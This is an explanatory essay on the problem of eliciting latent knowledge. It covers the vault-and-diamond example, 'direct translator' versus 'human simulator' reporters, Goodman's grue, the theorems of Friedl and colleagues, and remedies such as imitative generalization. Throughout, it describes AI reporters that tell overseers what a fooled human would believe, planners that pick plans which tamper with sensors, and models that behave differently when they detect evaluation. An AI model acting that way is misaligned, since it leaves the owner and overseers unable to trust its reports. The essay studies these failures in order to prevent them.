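# Explanations of a neural network that agree on its training data and diverge on new inputs

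## How two explanations can fit the same network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. The network turns an input into an output through a series of internal states, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. An explanation of the network describes how its weights and states produce its behavior, including what the states represent. Researchers fit and check explanations on inputs they already understand. Two explanations can pass all of those checks and still disagree about what the network represents on a kind of input nobody has checked.

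The standard case comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a network to report what it represents about the world, including facts its users cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces the problem with a story about a vault.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

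An owner keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators, too complicated for any person to operate, and has an AI system run it. The core of the system is a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the system took those actions. People judge samples of the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highest. Robots already plan in much this way. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes systems that propose actions, generate a video of the result and score the video against an objective.

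Because the score depends only on the predicted footage, an action sequence that lets the diamond be stolen can score as well as one that stops the thief, if it leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or tampers with the camera. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras at once, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault itself is already in a bad position.

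ARC would rather get the answer from the predictor. To forecast what a camera will show after elaborate tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, or it would get the footage wrong. So the information is probably somewhere in its internal state (ARC has separate criteria for when this amounts to "knowing"). A reporter is a function that takes that internal state and a question, and returns an answer in human terms. The obvious way to train one is to use scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault. People can follow everything that happens in these scenes, and any tampering is blatant, so they can write down the right answers. The hope is that the reporter keeps answering correctly in scenes they cannot follow.

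In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act as a sort of reporter. Each oracle receives another model's internal states and answers a question in plain English, such as whether a statement is true. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that the other model would hint at but never say.

### Two ways to answer

To say exactly how a reporter could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. Together these dependencies assign a probability to every combination of the variables' values, so someone who has observed some of the variables can calculate the probabilities of the rest.

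The predictor's net has variables for the early footage, the actions and the later footage, and many more for what happens in and around the vault. These may range from coarse facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, to fine details, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the early footage and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. The owner uses a different net to infer variables such as the diamond's location from the footage and the actions, and answers questions from those values. Christiano and colleagues grant that real networks are messier, but doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

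One possible reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a thief's pack". The translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the owner's variable to the value that matches the diamond's coordinates, and answers from that variable. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a replica on the pedestal, the diamond's coordinates lie inside the thief's pack, so the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is no.

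The human simulator takes far less from the predictor, copying only the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage. It then runs the owner's inference on them to work out what a person who saw that footage would think was happening. If a good replica is on the pedestal, the footage looks normal and the simulator answers yes.

An earlier post by Christiano, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts the difference into symbols. Write *s′* for a state of the world in the AI's model and *s* for a state in the human's model. *O′(s′)* is the footage that *s′* would produce, and *O(s)* the footage a human would expect from *s*. The intended map *c* takes *s′* directly to the matching *s*. The indirect map *c\** goes by way of the footage:

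*c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))*

The indirect map returns the probabilities a human would give to each state after seeing the footage *s′* produces. Let REAL′ be a state in which there is a cat in the room and FAKE′ one in which somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. The indirect map sends both to REAL, because it depends only on the footage, which is the same in both states. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the same pair of states with a diamond in place of the cat.

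Both reporters gave the same answers on the training scenes, and so got the same training loss, because what a person would believe about those scenes was also true. When the diamond stayed put, the footage showed it, and when the weak AI interfered with the camera, people could see that it had. Many less plausible functions also fit the training data, such as one that answers correctly until 2022 and says "banana" from then on. Christiano and colleagues set those aside on the ground that realistic training methods would rule them out. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it describes how the training answers were produced, by a person looking at footage and drawing a conclusion.

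The pair goes by several names. Christiano's post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls answering honestly the "intended policy" and answering so as to score well, for example by predicting what people would say, the "instrumental policy". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still uses "direct translator" and "human simulator". A related worry applies to existing reporters, which put a network's internal states into words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether they convey anything the model knows beyond its input or merely describe the text it was given. Like the human simulator, a reporter that only describes the text needs nothing from the network except a copy of its input.

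### One network, two readings

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the separate question of which of two networks training will produce. In their example, an agent is trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether a piece of code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, which differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. The honest agent, which predicts correctness, and what they call the "evaluation simulator", which predicts the verdict, are two different agents, and training could produce either.

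In the vault example, the predictor's weights are fixed. On a given input, it passes through the same internal state and forecasts the same footage whichever reporter the owner attaches. The two reporters are also trained functions, and they embody different explanations of what that state means for the owner's question about the diamond. On one explanation, a certain pattern in the state stands for a diamond. On the other, the way to answer the question is to take the part of the state that encodes the footage and work out what a viewer would conclude from it.

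A predictor with two bits of internal state is enough to show how two explanations can fit the same network. The first bit, *d*, is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not. The second, *s*, is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it does not, and it stands in for everything a viewer would conclude from the footage. Both bits help the predictor forecast later footage. If a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the picture may later tear, and what the camera shows then will depend on whether the diamond is still in the vault.

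In the scenes used to fit the reporter, *d* = *s* every time. Only the states (0,0) and (1,1) occur, and people answer the question "Is the diamond there?" with no for the first and yes for the second. A yes/no function of two bits has to specify four answers. Training settles two of them and leaves two open, so exactly 2 × 2 = 4 functions fit:

| Reporter's rule | (0,0), in training | (1,1), in training | (0,1), new: diamond gone, camera shows it | (1,0), new: diamond there, camera does not show it |
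|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* (direct translator) | no | yes | no | yes |
| *s* (human simulator) | no | yes | yes | no |
| *d* and *s* | no | yes | no | no |
| *d* or *s* | no | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows disagree on both new states. The other two are hybrids. "*d* or *s*" fails more seriously because it misses the theft, while "*d* and *s*" only raises a false alarm when the camera breaks. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that follows the "*d* or *s*" rule to save time, answering yes as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be in the room or that a person will believe it is.

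The letters *d* and *s* make the right answer look more obvious than it is. Someone who inspected the predictor would find two unlabeled numbers that are equal in every training scene. A million more scenes of the same kind would only add copies of the first two columns, and this can be proved in general.

### Agreement on a distribution, divergence at a new input

For the general case, take a fixed predictor and write *h(x)* for its internal state on input *x*. One explanation supplies a reporter *R₁*, which answers a question *q* with *R₁(h(x), q)*, and a rival explanation supplies *R₂*. The two explanations agree on a distribution *D* if

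*R₁(h(x), q) = R₂(h(x), q)*

for every input and question to which *D* gives a positive probability. They diverge at a new input *x\** if, for at least one question *q*,

*R₁(h(x\*), q) ≠ R₂(h(x\*), q).*

In the two-bit case, *D* assigns all its probability to scenes that produce (0,0) or (1,1), and any scene that produces (0,1) or (1,0) can be *x\**.

Here *D* is the distribution on which people fit and check the reporters. It may be much narrower than the predictor's training data, and probably is in the cases that matter, because training a predictor only on scenes where *d* and *s* agree would do little to make it compute separate numbers for them. Christiano and colleagues expect that a predictor for the vault would need training on increasingly sophisticated plans, well past the point where people can label what happened. Requiring perfect agreement is partly a simplification, since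 two reporters that differ on one scene in a billion would look identical in any test an owner could realistically run.

Even a rare divergence can matter, because a planner does not choose its inputs at random. Suppose one action sequence in a million tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could detect. An owner who checks a thousand random sequences has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A planner that searches ten million will find about ten, and if those ten have the best predicted footage, it will always choose one of them.

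There is some reason to expect that plans that tamper with the sensors would have the best footage. Protecting a real diamond from a capable thief is difficult and sometimes fails, whereas a fake picture of a safe diamond can be perfect. Christiano's post on world-model mismatches argues that corrupted sensors may allow a level of apparent security that no real vault could reach, so a search for apparent security may predictably end in hacked sensors. The reporter was supposed to prevent this by revealing whether the diamond is still there. If the reporter is the direct translator, it answers "no, the diamond is gone" for a tampering plan, and the plan is rejected. If it is the human simulator, it answers "yes" for the same plan, so the search can still select that plan, and the owner has a second false reason to feel safe.

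Current planners already show a milder version of the effect. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested systems that choose a robot's actions by generating a video of each candidate. In one example, a sharp video showed the tip of a robot arm reaching its target, but the action failed when the robot carried it out. A blurred and ghosted video of the same scene led to the best available action. Scoring more candidates can improve a plan, they note, but it also makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. These failures are ordinary errors, in which the model forecasts the wrong video. Better forecasting would not help in the vault, where the forecast is correct and the camera really will show a diamond.

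Waiting to see what happens may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* includes, among the situations a solution to ELK would have to handle, tampering that disconnects the camera and actuators from the world and replaces them with a convincing simulation. After that, nothing the owner does with the vault would reveal that anything is wrong.

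## Why training data cannot choose between them

Data can favor one explanation over another only where the two give the data different probabilities. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows this most clearly when written with odds. Let *T* be the hypothesis that the training answers follow the direct translator's rule, and *H* the hypothesis that they follow the human simulator's. Then

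*P(T | data) / P(H | data) = [P(data | T) / P(data | H)] × [P(T) / P(H)]*

The left side is the posterior odds, after seeing the data, and the last factor is the prior odds, before seeing it. The likelihood ratio between them compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. If the scenes are independent, it is the product of the ratios for each scene. When people label a scene correctly, both rules predict the label equally well, so the ratio for that scene is 1. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 4 against the translator therefore stays at those odds after any number of correctly labeled scenes.

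More data usually helps rule out a false hypothesis, provided that the hypothesis predicts the data differently from the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the probability of such a hypothesis will very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. The first visible theft rules out a reporter that always answers yes, but it can't distinguish the simulator from the translator because both answer correctly.

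Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, has the same limit even though it is not a Bayesian calculation. The two reporters have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on something else, such as the starting weights or how easily the network can represent each rule.

### Mistaken labels favor the human simulator

This kind of data can at best leave the translator tied with the simulator. Suppose a labeler mistakes a good replica for the diamond and writes that the diamond is there. The simulator models what a viewer would conclude, so it might give this label a probability of 0.99, while the translator gives it 0.01. The likelihood ratio for that scene is 99 to 1 in favor of the simulator. Each further mistake of this kind multiplies the odds by 99 again, so five mistakes multiply them by 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion. Correct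 labels don't offset this, because both rules predict them equally well. With five mistakes in a million labels, the simulator would be more probable than the translator unless the prior odds had favored the translator by more than about 9.5 billion to 1.

This applies only to mistakes that the simulator can predict, such as being fooled by a replica. If a labeler sees the theft but presses the wrong button, both rules predicted the other label, so the ratio is still 1. Friedl and colleagues likewise separate systematic mistakes, which an agent can learn to reproduce, from noise, which it cannot.

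Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a more forgiving loss that penalizes the reporter's answer only if people find it unambiguously worse than an alternative. This avoids penalizing an honest answer when people are merely unsure. But probabilities are hard to judge this way. If the diamond stays in the room, an answer of 10% is not unambiguously worse than one of 90%. Christiano and colleagues think a more realistic way of training the predictor would deal with this.

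Another proposal is to train a second AI to point out how a labeler might be wrong. If the labeler then declines to judge many of the scenes, this does little harm, provided enough confident labels remain. Needing fewer labels also helps, because a reporter that learns from 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But letting the reporter share weights with the predictor is a bad way to reduce the number needed, because the predictor may already contain a model of how people think, which would make the simulator easier to learn.

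Finally, developers can recheck the most influential labels. They would hold out from training some scenes on which the two reporters disagree, then calculate which training labels push the reporter toward the simulator's answers on those scenes. In the example above, they would need to find five labels in a million and correct or discard them.

All of these remedies bring the likelihood ratio back toward 1, but none can push it past 1 in the translator's favor. This is largely why Christiano and colleagues regard label errors as the lesser problem. If something else favored the translator, a few mistakes would not overturn that preference, but without it, even perfect labels would leave a tie. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, is more worried about errors, at least for very powerful AI, where he expects the best predictor of the labels always to include a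 model of the person giving them.

### Grue and constant companions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of this tie in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future time *t*, or blue and not observed before *t*. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after *t*.

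Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. Hilary Putnam and others questioned the more obvious answer, that "grue" is artificial because it mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts from. Entrenchment might rule out the reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and says "banana" afterwards, which is close to "grue". It helps less in ruling out the human simulator, which contains no date or odd exception. People also have no history of making predictions from any particular reading of a newly trained network's internal numbers.

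Another of Goodman's problems is even closer to the two-bit predictor, whose bits *d* (the diamond is there) and *s* (the camera shows it) were equal in every training scene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes his criticism of Rudolf Carnap's method for recovering properties, such as colors, from only a record of which experiences resemble each other. The method collects the largest groups whose members all resemble one another. In one example, three of six striped bars contain green, and all three also contain black. The method finds a group for black and a group for red, but none for green, because green never appears without black. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty".

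A companion example keeps five of the six bars and makes the sixth solid green. Because green now appears on its own, the method finds all three colors, which it could not do with any number of extra green-and-black bars. The equivalent in the vault would be one scene in which *d* and *s* differ and the label matches *d*.

### From a tie to an impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized the tie between such explanations in a set of theorems about trained agents. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which score the result. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent sees that variable before deciding.

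In one example, an AI receives a weather report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The diagram of this environment has arrows from sunshine to the measurements because sunshine influences them. There can be no arrow from sunshine to the score, because the developers have no record of sunshine. A change in circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge, replaces the probabilities of the affected variable and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Each such version of the environment is a "distribution". An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if it gets the best achievable expected score on each of them.

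An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer can be wrong for different reasons. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest, but it is wrong because his model of the world is wrong.

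Truthfulness and honesty coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change of circumstances must have learned nearly the true causal model. If the agent's observations determine the answer, the true model gives that answer a probability of 1. A close enough approximation gives it more than 1/2, so it is the agent's best guess. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a sensible way to train an honest agent.

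Training may reward more than one goal. An environment has "goal-environment ambiguity" between two scoring rules if the same behavior is optimal under both on every training distribution. Lemma 1 applies to an environment that is ambiguous between the intended scoring rule and a rival, where an agent pursuing the rival would score very badly under the intended rule on some new distribution. If training may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, it may output one that pursues the rival rule on new distributions.

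The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the rival score everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended score throughout training, so training may produce it. But it does very badly on the intended score under the new distribution.

The remaining theorems add an evaluator, who gives an answer a score of 1 when it matches the evaluator's own best guess (the verdict). Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes, meaning that for at least one question in training, the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because the best policy is to give the verdict, even when the agent's model contains a different, true answer.

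Mistakes by the evaluator matter more here than in the odds calculation, where a strong enough prior could outweigh a few of them. This is because the theorem requires the agent to be exactly optimal, and an honest agent is no longer optimal once the evaluator makes a learnable mistake. An agent that scores slightly below the best possible could still be honest.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions. If it would make mistakes on some other distribution, a training strategy that is indifferent among robustly capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares a score for giving the most probable true answer with a score for matching the evaluator. The two scores reward the same answers in training but different ones where the evaluator errs, so the result follows from Lemma 1. In the vault example, the training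 distributions are scenes that people can follow, and the distribution on which they err consists of scenes with tampering too subtle for them to notice.

Friedl and colleagues sum this up by saying that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem is narrower and covers only indifferent strategies. They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. The theorem therefore concerns what developers can be sure of, and gives no probability that training will go wrong. A method that nearly always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent if nobody knew that it did.

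The other assumptions matter less. Theorem 5.1 uses some conditions from Richens and Everitt, such as the agent's answer affecting only the score, but Theorem 5.2 does not need them. Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the owner's, which Christiano and colleagues consider very difficult. Dropping the assumption is unlikely to remove the ambiguity, since it arises even when the concepts are shared.

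Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, and Theorem 5.2 carries over easily to a reporter attached to a fixed predictor. The agent's decision becomes the reporter's answer, its observation becomes the predictor's internal state plus the question, and its score becomes agreement with the human label. Because the reporter need not have beliefs of its own, "honest" here means faithful to what the predictor represents. The translator and the simulator both get a perfect score on the training scenes, so a method that selects only by score may return either.

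### How much behavior does settle

In Theorem 5.2, the agent's goal is uncertain even if the agent understands the world perfectly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied the opposite case, in which observers know the goal and must infer the agent's model of the world from its behaviour. They also calculated how much uncertainty the evidence leaves.

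Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It has learned the effects of both exactly, on patients who fall into five equally common groups that nobody can tell apart. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. The AI will now advise patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Two models of the world fit everything anyone has observed, and they give these outcomes:

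| Patient group | Usual blood pressure | Good outcome on treatment 0 / 1, usual pressure (both models) | With pressure fixed at 1, model A | With pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
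| Share with a good outcome | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. The models differ only on groups 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is never 1 in the training data.

The data still narrow the possibilities somewhat. In groups 1 and 4, which have a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 works for both groups and treatment 0 works for only one, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. The other three groups make up 60% of patients and could shift that lead by up to 60 points in either direction. The AI's estimate could therefore put treatment 1 anywhere from 40 points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better. In a simple case like this one, observers can rule out a treatment exactly when the other treatment's lead among the patients they have seen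 at the new blood pressure is larger than the share of patients they have not seen at it.

Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in several environments tightens these limits. If observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, they can rule out nothing from the AI's behavior. Uncertainty about the AI's goal also widens the limits. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. The AI could then estimate that treatment 1 is as much as 64 points worse, rather than 40.

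The vault is at the unfavorable end of this scale because the training data contains none of the scenes that matter, which are those where *d* and *s* differ.

### The premise of indifference

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about testing whether a language model is aligned. If the model can detect signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of tests may fail to single out one hypothesis. The argument assumes that the possible hypotheses include some that agree on every test and differ elsewhere, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Restricting the hypotheses might avoid the problem. For example, if a reporter on the two-bit predictor could read only *d*, just one rule would fit the training answers, but developers would first have to know which number is *d*.

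Theorem 5.2 also relies on indifference. It assumes that the method scores only answers, does so on distributions where the evaluator is always right, is not known to favor any of the agents that score best, and must return one of them. Its conclusion may not hold if any of these assumptions is changed.

Developers could add training scenes that a viewer would get wrong but that are labeled correctly. Each such scene shifts the odds toward the translator, the opposite of what a mistaken label does. But the labels have to come from someone who knows more than the viewer, and a reporter could simulate that person instead, which would fail wherever that person is wrong. Harris and colleagues train a model on evaluators of varying quality and then ask it to answer as it would for an ideal one. Since the ideal evaluator is not in the training data, the result still depends on how the model extrapolates.

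The odds also depend on the prior. A known preference for short or fast reporters, for example, would break the tie without any new labels, but it would favor the simulator if the simulator were shorter or faster.

Evidence from inside the predictor adds information that its answers leave out. Two explanations that give the same answers in training can still disagree about what would happen to the forecast if someone changed *d* and left *s* alone. An experiment that makes this change could have a likelihood ratio far from 1. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, to provide feedback during training.

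The owner could also keep several reporters that fit the training data, instead of choosing one, and treat any disagreement on a new scene as a warning. This doesn't require odds, but at least one of the reporters has to be right about the scene. If the owner kept only the rules "*s*" and "*d* or *s*", both would answer yes when the thief took the diamond, so the owner would get no warning.

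## First view: train on checkable cases and add harder ones

Labeled cases can decide between two reporters that answer them differently. On the two-bit predictor, two such cases are enough. A correct label for the state (0,1) rules out the reporters that follow "*s*" and "*d* or *s*", and one for (1,0) rules out the reporter that follows "*d* and *s*", which leaves only the direct translator.

On one view, much the same approach will work for real predictors. Developers would train a reporter on questions people can check, look for other reporters besides the direct translator that also fit the training data, and label scenes where those other reporters give wrong answers.

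### Why honest answers might generalize

There may be few rival reporters to rule out. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, so a reporter that reads off the result has little left to do, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues don't think anyone can count on a reporter trained on easy scenes to answer honestly in hard ones, but they find it plausible at first sight, because translating what the predictor has computed may be the most natural way to answer.

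Christiano's post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) makes the case with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. People train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words, which they can check in a textbook and a dictionary. They then ask about tone, such as whether a speaker is angry or sad, which they can't check. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so it has the information. People can also penalize answers that are obviously the wrong kind, such as a dictionary definition in reply to a question about mood. The model could then either tell the truth about all three subjects or tell the truth about two and bluff convincingly about the third, and the first may be easier to learn.

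In the comments on that post, Christiano is more hopeful about reports than about decisions, because translating a model's internal vocabulary into English is the same task whatever the subject, while no single rule covers good decisions.

However, French is a favorable example, because the model's original training text probably includes people answering questions about French honestly but not people bluffing convincingly about it. For questions that nobody can answer, there are no honest examples to learn from. Christiano also notes that training offers few examples of the jump in difficulty that the reporter has to make. He divides questions into those people can answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and those people never get right. A reporter trained on the first three groups has only two such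 jumps to learn from and has to make a third.

Another hope is that a reporter that starts out honest will stay honest. The Alignment Research Center considers training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the one before, and updating the reporter for each one. Direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about the simplest predictor. A small update would then keep the translation working for each new predictor, whereas switching to human simulation would take a larger update.

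This is less convincing if the predictor learns a completely new way of forecasting. The predictor might give the new method only a little weight at first, but the reporter needs a whole new translation for it however small that weight is. If adding a human simulator is simpler than adding that translation, the reporter may translate only some of what the predictor has learned and answer as a human would about the rest.

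### Labels from someone who knows the trick

To rule out the human simulator with data, developers need scenes that would fool a viewer but that somebody can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person run the vault and try to fool the people watching. This operator writes the labels because they know what the plan was meant to do.

Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistake, so training on the operator's label penalizes it. The direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor recognized the attack.

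But the operator's plan relies only on things people understand, and the observer could follow it if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore simulate a much more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. Even this observer could not draw every conclusion that follows from what people know. If the operator encrypts a message, for example, decrypting it could take an impossible amount of computation.

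But the thorough simulator only has to do as well as the direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal after the attack, it must have identified weakness 9, and the thorough simulator, which reasons as well as it can in human terms, should be able to find the weakness too. If the predictor misses the weakness, both reporters get the answer wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument has complications, but if it holds, the operator's labels end one tie and leave the direct translator tied with the thorough simulator.

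The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses knowledge that no person has. For example, the AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the thorough simulator does not. Simulating a human operator instead of an observer would not help, because the operator could have hit on that plan only by luck and would not expect the tampering either.

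### Labels from better science

If the problem is that people don't understand transistors well enough, they could learn more about them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to understand the world better, from reading books to running experiments. They consider using AI assistants to speed this up. The assistants might be untrustworthy, and proposals such as debate and iterated amplification try to prevent this by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is easy, but assume for the sake of argument that it works.

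An operator who has learned the fact about transistors can use it in a plan and label the result. This rules out a reporter that reasons perfectly from what people knew before the assistants did their work, but not one that reasons from everything people know afterward.

That reporter would still fail if the predictor had learned something the assistants had not managed to teach anyone. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen because the predictor doesn't learn the way scientists do. Gradient descent's adjustments to its weights need not correspond to any experiment or argument, and for some kinds of knowledge gradient descent may take much less computation than scientific methods. For example, they suggest that a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, could take far less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a particular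 protein folds as it does.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor. If safety takes much more than that, they expect somebody will build the system without it. A developer willing to spend ten times as much might be able to label many more scenes.

Christiano and colleagues say only that gradient descent could plausibly learn things that science can't. They add that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. But a developer who relied on better science would need that to be true of every fact the AI could use for tampering, and nobody has shown that it is.

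### Adopting the best predictive model

If gradient descent finds better models than science does, perhaps people could use a similar search to improve their own understanding. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains it using pictures of dogs as an example.

Every husky in a set of labeled photographs is standing on snow. The photographs that still need labels include huskies on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a husky is any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half. Both rules fit the labeled photographs, but most people would find the first far more plausible. Imitative generalization uses that judgment. It searches for a set of written instructions *z* that maximizes

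*log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)*

Here *P(z)* is the probability a person assigns to the instructions *z* before seeing the data, and *P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)* is the probability a person who accepted *z* would assign to the correct label *yᵢ* for photograph *xᵢ*. Models learn to imitate both judgments because nobody could rate every candidate *z* by hand.

Suppose both rules give every correct label a probability of 0.99. Their sums are then equal for any number of photographs. If people find the rule about wolf-like dogs 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. People then use the higher-scoring rule to label some of the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels. That model never has to extrapolate from snow to grass, because people have already done so.

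In the vault, the search would be for the change to people's Bayes net that most improves their forecasts of the footage. The operator would adopt the improved net, use it to run the vault, and label what happened. The net could include facts that scientists would have been too slow to find, so the labels could rule out a reporter limited to what people had learned through science.

It is hard to find a form for *z* that people can understand and that still holds everything a network could learn. Written instructions that captured all of a vision model's knowledge would be extremely long, and Barnes is less sure how anyone would explain protein folding this way. She also considers using a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But a note describing the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the labeled photographs just as well as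 a correct note.

Here too, people might notice that the supposed husky detector responds to snow even when there are no ears, tail or fluffy coat, and reject the note as implausible. But they could do this only if they understood the network well enough to see the problem.

### When familiar concepts drop out

People might not be able to follow the best predictive model. Christiano and colleagues call the general problem an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of basic things a model uses to describe the world. Even if imitative generalization works perfectly, the net with the best forecasts may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It could also keep a variable's old name but change its meaning, which might be worse if nobody noticed. An operator who adopted that net could forecast what the camera would show but could not tell whether the diamond was still there.

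Christiano and colleagues give a small example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. They imagine people who live in such a world and can see only how many cells are alive in each large block. These people explain what they see using several kinds of object, including a "D", which has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. The best predictive model tracks individual cells, not Ds. Someone given this model would still have to discover that a D is a particular pattern of five live cells.

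A mismatch this tidy might not last long, because people can usually trace how a new physics accounts for the objects they already know. Christiano and colleagues think deep physical mismatches are unlikely anyway. An AI might also make long-range forecasts from social patterns without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's way of thinking doesn't break down into anything people would recognize as a concept. Their example is large language models, in which researchers could recognize some of the internal structure but a lot of it remained obscure.

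Even then, finding the translation may be easier than finding the model. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our world. It might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules, but perhaps only a few years to find the people and chairs in the running program. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it, but they want a procedure for recognizing the right match in any model, and they don't have one. So someone who has an unfamiliar network that forecasts well, and wants to know which part of it represents the diamond, still faces the original problem of finding a reporter.

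### The same tie, further out

These attempts fail in a similar way. Let *e* be what the best available labeler would conclude about a scene. Every label then equals *e*, and if all the labels are correct, *d* = *e* in every labeled scene. This is the two-bit example again with *e* in place of *s*. The labels now include scenes that would fool an ordinary viewer, so they can rule out a reporter that follows *s*, but they can't rule out one that follows *e*.

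The Alignment Research Center describes the pattern with a series of evaluators, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, each more careful or better informed than the last, whose judgments eventually converge on the truth. Developers train a reporter on labels from *H*(1) to *H*(*N*) and hope it learns to tell the truth. It could instead learn to simulate *H*(*M*), an evaluator that is somewhat better than any in the training data but can still be fooled.

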